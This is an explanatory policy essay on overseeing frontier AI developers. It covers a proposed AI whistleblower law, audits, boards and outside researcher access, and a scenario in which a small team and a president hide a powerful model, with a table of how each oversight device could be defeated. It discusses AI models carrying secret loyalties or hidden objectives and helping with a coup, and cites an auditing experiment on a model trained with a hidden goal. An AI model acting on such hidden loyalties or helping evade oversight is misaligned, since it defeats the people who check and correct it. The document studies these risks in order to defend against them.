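The United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still in committee when Legisletter's *S. 1792* described it in June 2026. The bill would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and would let them get their job back and receive twice their lost pay if the company punished them. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* stresses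 that the bill covers serious dangers as well as lawbreaking, since many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom a company hires to test its models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. AIWI (2026), an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes amendments that would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

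Congress had stronger proposals before it by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. Only the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

Six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September on audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary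 and set no date for the auditors to finish.

### Boards, audits and outside researchers

Stix and colleagues propose that two groups supervise a company's internal models. A team of employees would test each model before their colleagues could use it, looking for signs that it deceives its makers and, eventually, checking whether it would help with a coup. The team would report to an independent board, which would decide who, if anyone, could use the model and for what. The company would also give selected government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safeguards. In return, the government might offer help with security or access to electricity.

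Unlike most other safeguards, the board would act before anyone could misuse the model. Its weakness is that the company appoints it. Stix and colleagues mention OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board with the formal power to refuse may still lose when the staff and investors side with the chief executive. Stix and colleagues suggest that government officials could fill the board once models become important to national security, but this would not help if the government were involved in the misuse.

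Forethought's report focuses more on the people at the top. It recommends that contracts with governments and companies' own policies require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties. Companies would log how staff use powerful models and review the logs for patterns, because each step towards a coup may look harmless by itself. They could also build models to alert several outside bodies if someone asks for help with a coup.

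Detecting secret loyalties requires deeper inspection, because a model might follow every rule until whoever it secretly serves needs its help. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to make it. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. A real plotter might use better AI to defeat the auditors, which the developers in that experiment did not try to do. Forethought would therefore also divide each model's development among several teams, so that one person could not easily control the whole process.

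Finally, Forethought wants several parties to have access to any powerful capability. It would share planning and strategy tools widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, and restrict weapons research to supervised projects. This conflicts with Stix and colleagues, who recommend that companies let fewer employees use a model as it becomes more capable. Having fewer users makes theft and accidents less likely, but it also moves the company towards exclusive access. The two proposals can be combined if auditors and experts working for legislators keep their access when ordinary employees lose theirs.

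Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* relies more on the public. He wants companies to publish internal test results and safety arguments and open internal models to 10,000 outside researchers. He also wants chief executives to declare that building AGI in secret would be wrong and promise not to do it. Governments would then turn the promises into rules. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the companies' safety arguments. He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions.

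### Fifty people and a president

Suppose 50 people at an American AI company have a model far better than any on the market. They have told no one outside the company except the US president, who supports them and hopes to use the model against political opponents. Many of the usual oversight mechanisms depend on the executive branch acting on bad news, so they are much weaker here.

| Device | How the president or the team could defeat it | Would it still work? |
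|---|---|---|
| Duty to report that a secret exists | File nothing | Only if someone can spot the missing report |
| Gang of Eight briefing | Hold it late and without staff, or not at all | Barely |
| Committee led by the opposition | Refuse documents and fight in court | Yes, but slowly, and only once it has a lead |
| Inspector general | Dismiss him | No |
| Records and release dates | Destroy or classify the files | Afterwards, if someone else holds copies |
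| Reports to a state regulator | Omit the model, or claim federal secrecy | Perhaps |
| Company oversight board | Replace its members | Probably not |
| Independent audit of models and computing power | Choose a friendly auditor | Yes, if the auditor also answers to others |
| Outside access to internal models | Leave this model off the list | Not for this model |
| Whistleblower channel | Discredit the insider | Yes, if it leads outside the executive branch |

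Oversight mechanisms are most likely to work when the president cannot dismiss the person who receives the information. A congressional committee run by the other party is one example. Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, which would give them the power to subpoena companies and the Republican administration. But because a company is paying for this project, Congress could not stop it by refusing to fund it, as it could in principle have done with the atomic bomb.

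A state regulator also doesn't answer to the president, but California's law would help less than it seems to. According to the California Assembly, the final amendments excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from the risks the law covers. The team could say it was advising the president, which is usually lawful. If it left the model out of its reports, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation.

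An auditor might find the model without being told about it, by checking how computing power is used. Even if fifty people keep the secret, a frontier model runs on many chips, and somebody has records of what those chips are doing. Forethought recommends that companies disclose how they use their computing power. An auditor with those records could ask about a large block of chips that isn't assigned to a named project. This would work better if the cloud company or data centre supplied the records directly, since the team could falsify its own.

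The most useful source would still be one of the 50. If each of them independently had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of reporting the project to someone able to act, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. If only five had legal protection and the other 45 stayed silent, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent. A law that protects only safety staff would therefore lose most of the possible warnings. The real chance could be much lower, because the team's leaders would choose loyal people and the president could call a whistleblower a traitor, as Kokotajlo expects.

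Audits for secret loyalties and rules about who commands robots would matter later, if the team tried to put its model into the armed forces. A president could waive rules that exist only as executive policy, but would find it harder to waive a statute or control several competing suppliers. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It hopes that safeguards will be harder to remove if they are already in place and take little effort to maintain, and that some leaders will never think of seizing power if no easy opportunity appears.

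### Capture, leaks and rivals

Overseers can come to side with the people they oversee, because they depend on those people for information, share their secrets and may want to work for them later. Saltonstall's reluctance to ask and the surveillance court's approval rate are consistent with this, though neither proves it. An auditor whom an AI company chooses and pays has an even clearer conflict of interest. It would help to include overseers who gain from finding fault, such as opposition politicians, and to let someone other than the company choose the auditor. Adding more overseers would help less if they all had the same background.

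Defenders of secrecy also say that each new overseer might leak, and the risk does rise with numbers. If 30 legislators and staff were told a secret, they would add less than 1 per cent to the risk of exposure each year at the leak rate Grimes calculated for the FBI laboratory. At the higher rate found by counting only the 28 hair analysts, they would add about 12 per cent. Neither rate is based on leaks by legislators. Pozen, writing in 2010, knew of nobody in or outside the Bush administration who had offered any evidence that telling Congress makes leaks much more likely. A Dissent Channel may prevent some leaks by giving unhappy officials somewhere else to complain.

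The danger of sharing a secret with overseers depends on what they can do with it as well as how many there are. A senator who learns that a model exists cannot run it, and a researcher who uses it through a monitored connection cannot copy its weights. Restricted access can still fail, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors who need the weights or the training code pose a greater danger, so they could work on the company's own computers.

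Public disclosure could also help rivals. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and the White House will exaggerate this risk, partly because explaining why a model is safe does little to help anyone build a faster one. Detailed test results are more useful to competitors, so companies could give them to regulators and legislators first and publish them a few months later, when rivals would have less to gain. In a very fast race, though, a small group might need only those few months to gain power.
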